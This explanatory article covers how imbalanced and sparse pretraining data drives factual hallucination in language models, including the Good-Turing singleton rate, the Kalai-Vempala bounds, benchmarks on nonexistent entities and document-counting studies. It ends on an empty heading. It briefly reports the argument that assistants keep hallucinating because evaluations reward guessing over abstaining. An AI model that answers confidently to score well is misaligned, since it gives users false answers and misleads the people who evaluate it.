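# How imbalanced pretraining data produces factual hallucinations in large language models

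## What it means for a fact to be rare in training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In a stage called pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant such as ChatGPT. The model learns many facts along with grammar and style, but it also produces false statements about the world in the same confident prose as true ones. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a factual hallucination, though some researchers prefer the word confabulation.

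How often a fact appeared in a model's training text is a good predictor of whether the model gets it right. Dante's birthplace appears in thousands of documents, while that of a provincial clerk who died in 1890 may appear in one or none.

### How a model learns a fact

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a text of N tokens it is

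L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

If the text reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds nothing.

The formula has no term for truth and weights every token equally, so a fact's effect on the weights depends on how often the fact appears. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the expected adjustment from a fact as proportional to its share of the training text. A rare fact changes the weights only occasionally, and updates from more common material can overwrite those changes. A model can often lower its loss more by learning a generic continuation than by learning the rare true one. The survey's example is a model that describes someone born in eighteenth-century France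 as a peasant.

Because the loss is averaged over all the training data, it can look normal even when the model is learning rare facts slowly. For example, *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pretraining with four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that requires less compute, slows the learning of rare facts without the loss curve showing it.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), uses the example of Dante and Florence, for which the triple would be (Dante, born in, Florence). Two triples can be logically equivalent, yet a model may confirm only one of them. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, by He, He and colleagues (2025), describes a model that confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named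 Raul Maradona but failed to confirm that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

An exposure is one instance of the model processing a text that states a given fact during training. The wording can change between exposures. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, each exposure to an invented person is a newly generated biography of six sentences in random order, each built from one of five templates. A person in the eight-exposure group therefore appears in eight different texts.

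A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The same weights store many facts at once, unlike a table with one row per fact. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, cite an estimate of roughly two bits of knowledge per weight, which would give a model with a billion weights room for about 250 megabytes. They describe recall as a signal that has to rise above noise. The signal gets stronger with f, the fact's frequency in training. The noise comes from overlap with other stored facts and shrinks as N, the number of dimensions available for storing facts, goes up. Recall succeeds when f^β > 1/√N, for some exponent β. This account is consistent with their data, but they say others could be too.

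Closed-book questions test parametric memory by giving a model a question, perhaps with a few solved examples, but no background text. A model may answer wrongly even if the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage separately by giving models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and checking whether they could supply the fact itself. Leading models supplied most of the rare facts this way but still missed many of them when asked directly. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so even the rare ones had some prominence.

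### Head and tail

Word counts in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, and so do mentions of people, places and concepts. Sort the items from most to least frequent, and the count at rank k is proportional to k^−α, where the exponent α is usually 1 or a little more. Smith and colleagues estimated 1.24 for some 65,000 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. If the top item appears a million times, the law gives these counts:

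| Rank | Count if α = 1 | Count if α = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 57,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 10 | less than 1 |

The few most frequent items are the head, and the many remaining items are the tail. Real corpora look much the same. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities (people, places, works and so on) in English Wikipedia. Of the roughly 4.3 million with at least one hyperlink, 993,000 have exactly one, another 2.2 million have between two and ten, and 13,000, or 0.3%, have more than a thousand. In a separate study by He and colleagues, about two thirds of the entity names from a large knowledge base occurred fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open training corpus, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

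*RPDR* (2026) counts a question as long-tail if the frequency of its subject falls below a threshold, and different studies set different thresholds. But even a frequently mentioned subject can have rare facts. According to Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, "Luxembourg" occurs 6.8 million times in the training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of fully open models, compared with 441 million times for "China". Text that mentions Luxembourg 6.8 million times will name its capital often, but probably rarely names its finance minister in 1931.

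### Wrong answers and missing answers

Failing to recall a fact does not oblige a model to say something false. Faced with a closed-book question, it can give the correct answer, give a false one, or abstain, for instance with "I don't know". Low recall becomes hallucination only when the model answers anyway. Accuracy and hallucination rate are therefore different measures, as two imaginary models show, each with 100 questions about rare facts:

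| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 | 30 |
| False answers | 70 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 70% | 10% |
| False answers, as a share of questions attempted | 70% | 25% |

The two models recall facts equally well, but Model A gives users false answers seven times as often. The last two rows use different denominators, and either can be reported as a "hallucination rate", so the term is easy to misread.

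Many studies score only correctness. Kandpal and colleagues compared each output with a list of accepted answers, so "I don't know" would score the same as an invented answer. Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted answers out of the score, though there were few in their tests. Neither method directly measures how often a model hallucinates.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether models abstain when asked about more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Because no description of such a thing can be correct, the hallucination rate is defined as the share of queries on which the model fails to abstain. Among six small and mid-sized models, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of the low rates reflect general caution, because models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain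 on real ones. The average rate was 16.2% when models were asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means.

Training after pretraining also affects how often an assistant makes things up. Badhe and colleagues describe how it can push assistants to hedge or decline to answer when a question is obscure. A fact's frequency in the pretraining text may be a good guide to recall, but it isn't enough to predict how often a particular assistant will make things up.

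### Scarcity and competition

A fact is scarce when it appears too few times in the training data for the model to store it. Suppose a local newspaper once printed the year a village bakery opened, and no other text repeats it. The model trains on that sentence once among trillions of tokens, which barely changes its weights, so it has no stored year to retrieve when asked about the bakery.

In competition, a frequent fact or association displaces a less frequent one in the answer, even though the model may have seen both many times. For example, Brazil has about fifteen times the area of France, but the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Chan and colleagues found that when asked which of two countries is larger, models early in training tend to pick the name they have seen more often. *RPDR* describes the case where the less frequent fact is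 also obscure, and the model confuses this long-tail fact with a more popular one.

The two causes are easy to confuse because they can produce similar errors. A model with no trace of the bakery's opening date still has to put something after "opened in", most likely a common filler. When Smith and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3 8B, for scholarly references on 24 topics, the surname Smith appeared in its answers on every topic. A common wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that competition caused the error. A cleaner test, at least in principle, is to remove the popular rival from the training data. The right answer should return if competition was the cause, but another wrong answer will replace the rival if the fact was never stored.

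Scarcity alone cannot explain why some facts are hard to recall even though, as Calderon and colleagues found, the model has stored them. Competition is one possible explanation. Another is the direction of the question, because models often fail when a question goes from object to subject but the training text went from subject to object.

### How researchers measure rarity

Most developers keep their training text private. Even with an open corpus, nobody can count exactly how often a fact appears, because that would mean finding every text that states it in any wording.

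The closest approximation to counting how often a fact is stated is to count the documents that name both its subject and its object. Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, software that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training data, which took about three weeks. For each question, they then counted the documents containing both entities. One large model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with ten such documents to above 55% on questions with ten thousand. However, a document can name both entities without stating how they are related. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and a further 27% contained something relevant. Counting only the subject or only the answer takes less work and correlates with accuracy overall, but the correlation vanished for rare facts,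 where the pair appeared together fewer than five times.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) refines the idea by requiring both names in the same sentence and accepting aliases, so "Boeing" can stand for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". Gottesman and colleagues also count indirect mentions such as "the team", and found that their count of passages containing both entities tracked accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did.

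Exact string counts are much faster to obtain. A search index called Infini-gram can count how often a sequence of tokens occurs in a whole corpus in about thirty milliseconds. The count for a sentence is a lower bound, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, because the search misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. The count for a name can be too high or too low. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal, and misses "the Bills". Adding aliases to the search can add false matches. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the precision of one such search fell to 27% as it returned more passages. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps two counts, one for all mentions of an entity and one for mentions under the particular name in the question.

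When training text is closed, researchers estimate how often something appears in it from proxies that measure public attention, such as Wikipedia page views, citation counts and numbers of scholarly works. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with mention counts for 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens of open training data. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 overall but 0.10 among the rarest entities. Part of that drop comes from looking at a narrower range, which tends to shrink correlations (among the most popular entities it was 0.41). Page views can still separate famous entities from obscure ones, and Calderon and colleagues use them this way to compare the top and bottom fifths of their pages, but they are close to useless for ranking obscure entities against one another.

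Smith and colleagues use the number of scholarly works on a topic as a proxy for training frequency, and a paper's citation count as a sign of how well the training text covers that paper. They acknowledge that the first measure is ambiguous, because a topic with more papers offers more repetition but also has more separate facts to learn.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical theory derives expected errors from quantities such as the singleton rate, which is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls such facts monofacts. The theory applies to idealised models, however, and gives little indication of which false answer will appear. Counts in open corpora link accuracy to real training text, though rare facts might be harder for other reasons too. Tests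 of deployed models cover the systems people use, usually with only a proxy for frequency. Controlled training runs can establish cause because the experimenter sets the number of exposures, but many use small models and invented facts. Studying a model's probabilities and internals can show whether the right answer was present but ranked below another. This evidence bears most directly on scarcity versus competition, although a signal inside the network may not drive the output. Trials of remedies show whether changing the data changes the answers, but a remedy can work even if the problem it targets was not the original cause.

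## The statistical argument that facts seen once lead to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained only on true sentences must sometimes write false ones, whatever its architecture. The minimum rate of false sentences depends on the singleton rate, the share of training observations whose fact appears only once.

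The proof covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule predicts. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that never saw the sentence cannot work out what that person ate. By contrast, 572 < 120523 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a model can get it right without having seen those two numbers together. Many facts fall in between, such as the birthplace of a man called Giovanni Rossi, which nobody can deduce from his name, though Italy is a good guess.

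### Estimating what the training data left out

No training set contains every fact. The missing mass is the probability that one more document from the same source would state a fact that the training data lack. It measures a share of text rather than of facts, so a million unseen facts can have a small missing mass if people rarely write about them.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, because that would require documents that are not in the sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the singleton rate.

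To see why, take one document out of a training set and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. If the fact is a singleton, it doesn't. The singleton rate is therefore the share of documents that would be news to someone who had read all the rest, and the next document to arrive is in nearly the same position. In symbols, if each document states one fact and fact i has probability pᵢ:

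expected missing mass after n documents = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

expected singleton rate in n documents = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only in the exponent, by one document. The estimate will be somewhat off in any sample, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however common or rare the facts are.

Suppose 1,000 documents each state one person's birthday. Two hundred people appear once, and 100 people appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though the 200 singletons make up two thirds of the 300 people. Roughly one in five further documents will be about someone who isn't among the 300.

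The errors the theory predicts come from people who never appeared in the training data. The number of singletons is used only to estimate how much the data left out. The theory does not imply that the model will get the 200 singletons wrong, since a model with a perfect memory would reproduce all 300 birthdays correctly, including those that appeared once.

### The Kalai-Vempala bound

In Kalai and Vempala's idealised setting, every training document is true, states at most one fact and comes independently from the same unchanging source. The model writes without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share of its output that states something false. For any training method, with probability at least 1 − δ:

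hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents and δ is the accepted risk that the inequality fails. e^(−s) is an upper bound on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. For lunches or literature references it is tiny, because far more plausible false ones exist than true ones. The last term allows for error in the Good-Turing estimate.

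A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to text by grouping all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group equals the share of real documents that make a statement in that group. For example, a model may give each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.02%, for a total of 20%. If 20% of real documents make one of these statements, the model is calibrated on the group, even if only ten of the 1,000 are true. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each statement and the probability that statement would have if its group's real share were spread evenly over the group. It lies between 0 and 1.

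Calibration is a weak requirement. A model can meet it perfectly by giving every plausible statement the same probability, even though such a model is useless. A model that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood, but its miscalibration is at least 20%, because it gives zero probability to unseen facts that have a total probability of 20% in real text. The lower bound on its error rate therefore falls to zero.

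The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next real document states an unseen fact with a probability close to the singleton rate.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, nearly the same probability. Calibration only fixes the totals of groups, so a group that mixes seen and unseen statements could shift some probability to the seen ones. The shift is small because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones.
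3. The model has no clue which unseen statements are true. Each has the same small chance, so nearly all of the probability in step 2 lands on false statements.
4. Steps 2 and 3 hold on average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns them into a guarantee that holds with high probability. This is where the division by δ comes from.

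If 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, and the model gives the million a total probability of 20%, then on average 0.02% of its output will be new truths and 19.98% will be falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also proved that the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for models that are close to calibrated can't be higher than the singleton rate.

Step 3 depends on an assumption Kalai and Vempala call regularity, under which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real facts often violate it. For example, once the training data contain someone's birthday, every other date for that person is false. Kalai and Vempala can relax the assumption so that the most likely unseen statement is up to r times as likely as the average one, but this multiplies the third term by r. For people who eat the same lunch every day, r becomes too large for the bound to be useful, and a model can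 learn their habits and guess correctly.

Science is an even clearer exception, because the missing mass that forces a model into error on birthdays can include guesses worth making. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* notes that under regularity a model has almost no chance of stating a new truth. The paper instead assumes a frontier of candidates that are more plausible than the rest. If each candidate on the frontier has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery there for every hallucination. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets with higher singleton rates led to more discoveries.

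The small terms in the bound can be large. With δ = 1% and the 1,000 birthday documents, the last term is 0.196, which cancels nearly all of the 20% singleton rate. The third term is 300/364, or 0.82, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and more training data does not reduce it. At this level of confidence, the 2024 bound guarantees nothing about birthdays, although it works for facts with many more possible falsehoods.

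### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, removed this weakness and extended the argument to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". *Nature* accepted a version of the paper under a new title, according to Georgia Tech's notice *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

They start from a sorting task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements to sort are valid ones that come up as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do the sorting. If there are E possible errors, call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements:

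error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − calibration gap

Suppose the sorter accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above the threshold of 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. Suppose the sorter also rejects valid statements that account for 10% of real text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of the output, which is very little, so the rest of that 10% must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because the model's error rate is about the sum of the sorter's two failure rates, 20%, while the sorter's error rate is their average, 10%.

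So a model that writes without errors must also be good at telling valid statements from errors, and anything that makes them hard to tell apart leads to errors in writing. A missing fact is one such obstacle, but others have nothing to do with rarity. Kalai and colleagues discuss trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the earlier pronoun is too far back. It gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however often they appear in its training data.

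The calibration gap in this version is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text to which the model assigns a probability above a single threshold, 1/E. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should make this gap small. If all the model's probabilities above the threshold are multiplied by some factor and the whole distribution is rescaled to sum to one, the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, measured where the factor is 1, equals the gap. A slight adjustment would therefore lower the loss whenever the gap isn't zero. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, so the bound applies most directly to base models.

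### The singleton theorem

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set of possible answers. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that receives a real answer exactly once among N training examples. With W as the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

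error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

For birthdays W is 364, and the second term costs half a percentage point instead of 82. The sampling term is still large in small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap, the formula gives these minimum error rates for birthdays:

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | none |
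| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

In the example with 1,000 documents, 20% is therefore a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient training method that produces a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate plus 13/√N. For large datasets, this upper limit is close to the theorem's lower limit.

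A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model has a large calibration gap, equal to the share of training examples that give a real answer. Pretraining discourages this behavior because it rewards a model for matching the training text, and people seldom write a document to say that they don't know someone's birthday. Still, because a model can avoid errors by abstaining, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucinations persist in finished assistants largely because tests reward guessing.

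### Giving up calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a developer might hope to avoid errors by giving it up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this only works if the model never writes anything new. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. Under regularity, with probability at least 1 − δ:

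hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

If K is a millionth of U and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. True unseen statements are so scarce that a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements mostly produces false ones, and a model that puts all its probability on one has almost certainly picked a false one.

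The result of Das and Srivastava also holds for a training set of any size. Kalai and Vempala's bound, in the form given earlier, assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency and the same chance of being true. Without the equal-frequency assumption, its error term grows with the number of documents until the bound no longer limits anything, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus could end hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that innovates at a fixed rate.

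The result holds under weaker assumptions than the original, but it guarantees very little when expressed in terms of missing mass. A calibrated model's guaranteed hallucination rate is then about the missing mass divided by K + 1. With a million possible facts and a missing mass of 20%, that is 0.00002%, so the result is far too weak to predict how often a model will err.

Both papers count a statement as true if the source of the training data could produce it, which Das and Srivastava acknowledge is a peculiar notion of truth. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination, even if it is correct.

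Das and Srivastava tested their idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four large language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. However, this tests whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether it is true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship extends to modern language models. In its simplest form it probably doesn't, because an assistant constantly writes new sentences, and many of them restate or combine things it has read. They suggest counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far from anything in the training data. In their small experiment, this measure also closely followed the judges' ratings.

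### Tests on film facts and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound experimentally. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They repeated each fact a random number of times and varied the distribution of these repeats to obtain different singleton rates. From each collection, they drew 10,000 statements at random to train a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. The model then generated 10,000 statements, and they counted any that did not match a true fact as a hallucination.

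As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be half the singleton rate without violating the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

The experiment shows that the two rates move together when the researchers control the data, but it is less clear that missing mass was the reason. A bigram model can make errors about facts it has seen, because after a director's name it may continue with the genre and year of another film by the same director. Das and Srivastava ran a similar test on seven-item biographies, using a dataset from Miao and Kearns. Models that looked back at three or more items rarely produced anything new, although they were trained on the same data, with the same singleton rate, as models that looked back at fewer. Miao and Kearns found that the size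 of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its size.

The researchers also fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on biographies written in ordinary prose. The models again hallucinated more when the singleton rate was higher. Lower rates also shortened the plateaus during which the models learned little. Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating a small share of the training examples also reduced hallucination.

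The bound is harder to apply outside controlled experiments, because miscalibration depends on how often facts occur in the source as a whole, which nobody knows. Miao and Kearns replace miscalibration with a measure that compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training sample. In the bigram tests, where they could compute both, the two measures were strongly correlated.

### Why a skewed corpus can have a lower singleton rate

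Miao and Kearns also found lower singleton rates in distributions with heavier tails, where a few facts are repeated very many times. This may seem at odds with the idea that imbalance causes hallucination. The rate falls because, when the number of documents is fixed, each extra document about a famous person replaces one about someone else and rarely adds a singleton.

Imagine a world of 1,000 people and a corpus of 1,000 documents, each of which states one person's birthday. In the even corpus, every document is equally likely to be about any of the 1,000. In the skewed corpus, the chance of being the subject follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, so the most famous person comes up 1,000 times as often as the last. On average, the counts come out like this:

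| | Even corpus | Skewed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| People who appear exactly once | 368 | 209 |
| Singleton rate | 37% | 21% |
| People who never appear | 368 | 666 |
| Chance that the next document is about someone new | 37% | 21% |
| Chance that a person picked evenly from the 1,000 is missing | 37% | 67% |

The skewed corpus leaves out far more people, yet it has the lower singleton rate because text from the same source seldom mentions the people it leaves out. The bound weights each error by how often the fact comes up in that source. A model trained on the skewed corpus would be better for a user who asks about famous people as often as the web mentions them, but much worse for one who asks about everyone equally. Kalai and colleagues assume in their theorem that questions follow the same distribution in training and in use. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error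 rates when it fails.

In this theory, errors therefore come from scarcity rather than from imbalance itself. Frequent facts matter only because they take up documents that could have contained rarer ones. The theory also leaves out competition between facts. If the model doesn't know a birthday, all 364 wrong dates are equally plausible, and nothing draws the answer towards the birthday of a more famous person with a similar name.

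### Facts seen more than once

The theory treats one exposure as enough to learn a fact. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in its training data. They apply this to book and article references, which language models are notorious for inventing. Most papers appear in several places, such as their authors' web pages and publication indexes, so the missing mass for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references anyway because they lack the capacity to store them all.

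Real models need many more than one exposure to learn a fact. The large model that Kandpal and colleagues tested still missed most questions whose subject and answer appeared together in ten documents, and many of the missed facts must have been in its training data. In the theory, these facts would count as observed and add nothing to the minimum error rate. The actual error rate may therefore be far above the minimum for a model that fails to retain much of its training data.

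Copying makes the singleton rate hard to interpret. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent documents, but websites copy from each other, and ten copies of an obituary are not ten independent reports of a birthday. Developers work hard to remove duplicates before training. If they delete nine of the ten copies, the birthday becomes a singleton and the singleton rate rises, even though the corpus is missing the same facts as before.

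## Counting facts in open training corpora

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can count how often each fact appears in it and compare the counts with which facts the model gets right. Kandpal and colleagues did this in 2022 for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and later counting studies largely follow their design. The BLOOM models have 560 million to 176 billion parameters and were trained on the ROOTS corpus, of which the researchers counted only the English part. The GPT-Neo models have 125 million to 20 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile.

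### The entity-linking pipeline

The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For each question, the pipeline works as follows:

1. An entity linker called DBpedia Spotlight reads the whole training corpus and tags the people, places and works it recognises. For each entity, the pipeline stores a list of the documents that mention it.
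2. The same linker tags the question together with all its accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy".
3. The pipeline takes the most common entity among the accepted answers, here Florence, as the answer entity.
4. From the entities in the question, it takes the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity. Here that is Dante.
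5. It counts the documents that appear on both lists. Kandpal and colleagues call them relevant documents.

The researchers dropped a question if the linker found no entity in the question or the answer, or if no document contained both entities. They reasoned that a count of zero was probably a linking error. Their results therefore don't cover facts that are entirely missing from the corpus.

Step 4 can inflate the count. For example, TriviaQA includes a question about which New York building a certain architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. If the linker tags "New York" in the question, the pipeline may count every document that mentions both New York and the Chrysler Building, even though few of them name the architect.

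About 60% of the documents the pipeline identifies as relevant contain at least some relevant information, but only a third contain enough to answer the question. A question with a count of ten therefore has about three documents from which a model could learn the fact. The counts are better for ranking questions than for estimating how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact.

### Accuracy rises with the count

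Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four solved examples before each question. They grouped the questions by document count, with each group covering a tenfold range. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% at ten documents to above 55% at 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The trend was the same on Natural Questions and for the GPT-Neo models.

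Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Both were trained on the same corpus, so the smallest model was failing on facts that appeared very often in its training data.

The number of documents that mention both names in a pair predicts accuracy better than the count for either name alone, because famous names appear alongside many others. Florence appears in many documents, but only the few that also mention an obscure notary born there help a model answer a question about that notary. Counts for single names correlate with accuracy overall only because they tend to rise and fall with the pair count, which is why the correlation vanished for the rarest pairs.

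The pair count also best predicts how models represent facts internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how closely a linear function approximates the way a model gets from a subject to its object, for relations such as a company and its CEO. In two OLMo models, this score correlated at 0.82 with the pair count, 0.66 with the subject count and 0.59 with the object count.

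*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) replaced the entity linker with a language model that reads the documents. It used nanochat, a family of small models trained only on 97 million educational web pages. For each question, a search engine fetched the 100 best-matching pages, and a program kept those containing the answer. A language model then read the text around the answer and checked whether it answered the question. This step removes pages that contain the right words by chance, such as one that mentions Rihanna but has nothing to do with the song in the question. It cut the share of Natural Questions with at least one supporting page from 73.9% to 66.2%.

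Nanochat models with about two billion weights were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on questions with one to five. Models with 561 million weights showed no such increase, but they answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

Gu and colleagues also tested the questions for which they had found no supporting page. On Natural Questions, one of the two-billion-parameter models answered 0.8% of these correctly, compared with 19.6% of the supported questions. On a second question set, SQuAD, it answered 1.5% of the unsupported questions correctly and 11.4% of the supported ones. Some of the missing answers may have been in pages outside the top 100, but if so, the model made little use of them.

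### Whether questions about rare facts are harder

The link between counts and accuracy could be misleading if questions about rare facts were inherently harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on a subset of Natural Questions that five annotators had each answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, scoring one annotator at a time against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. The researchers suggest that questions about rare entities tend to be simpler, and that the Wikipedia articles about those entities are shorter. GPT-Neo models showed much the same pattern as people when given the right paragraph to read.

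The comparison shows that the questions about rare facts aren't badly worded or confusing. But because the annotators were reading rather than recalling, the comparison can't show whether rare facts are harder to memorise or harder to guess. A model that has never read about a politician may still guess the right country from the politician's name, but it can't guess the name of a village that way.

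When Gu and colleagues gave nanochat models a passage from the training data that contained the answer, accuracy still generally rose with the number of supporting pages, though less steeply than without the passage. They conclude that stored knowledge helps a model even when the prompt contains the answer. Another possible explanation is that the passages about rare answers were less clear.

### Retraining without the relevant documents

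To test whether relevant documents caused the right answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte web corpus, and a second model from scratch on a reduced copy. To make the copy, they drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of C4.

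The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had also done poorly on those.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on questions whose documents remained would have been a better control, since it would show how much the shorter training alone lowered accuracy. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on frequent facts.

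The experiment is good evidence that models recall frequent facts because of the documents that mention both entities. But the researchers only removed text, so it doesn't prove that adding documents would help models recall rare facts. Losing a fact when thousands of documents are removed doesn't show that ten more documents would be enough to teach a model a rare one. Testing this requires adding text, as experiments with injected facts do.

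The result also fits both scarcity and competition. Deleting the documents that mention Dante and Florence leaves those that mention Dante and Ravenna, where he died. A model trained on the rest might say he was born in Ravenna because it never learned that he was born in Florence, or because it learned this only weakly and associates him more strongly with Ravenna. Kandpal and colleagues report how often the answers were wrong but not what the wrong answers were.

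### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

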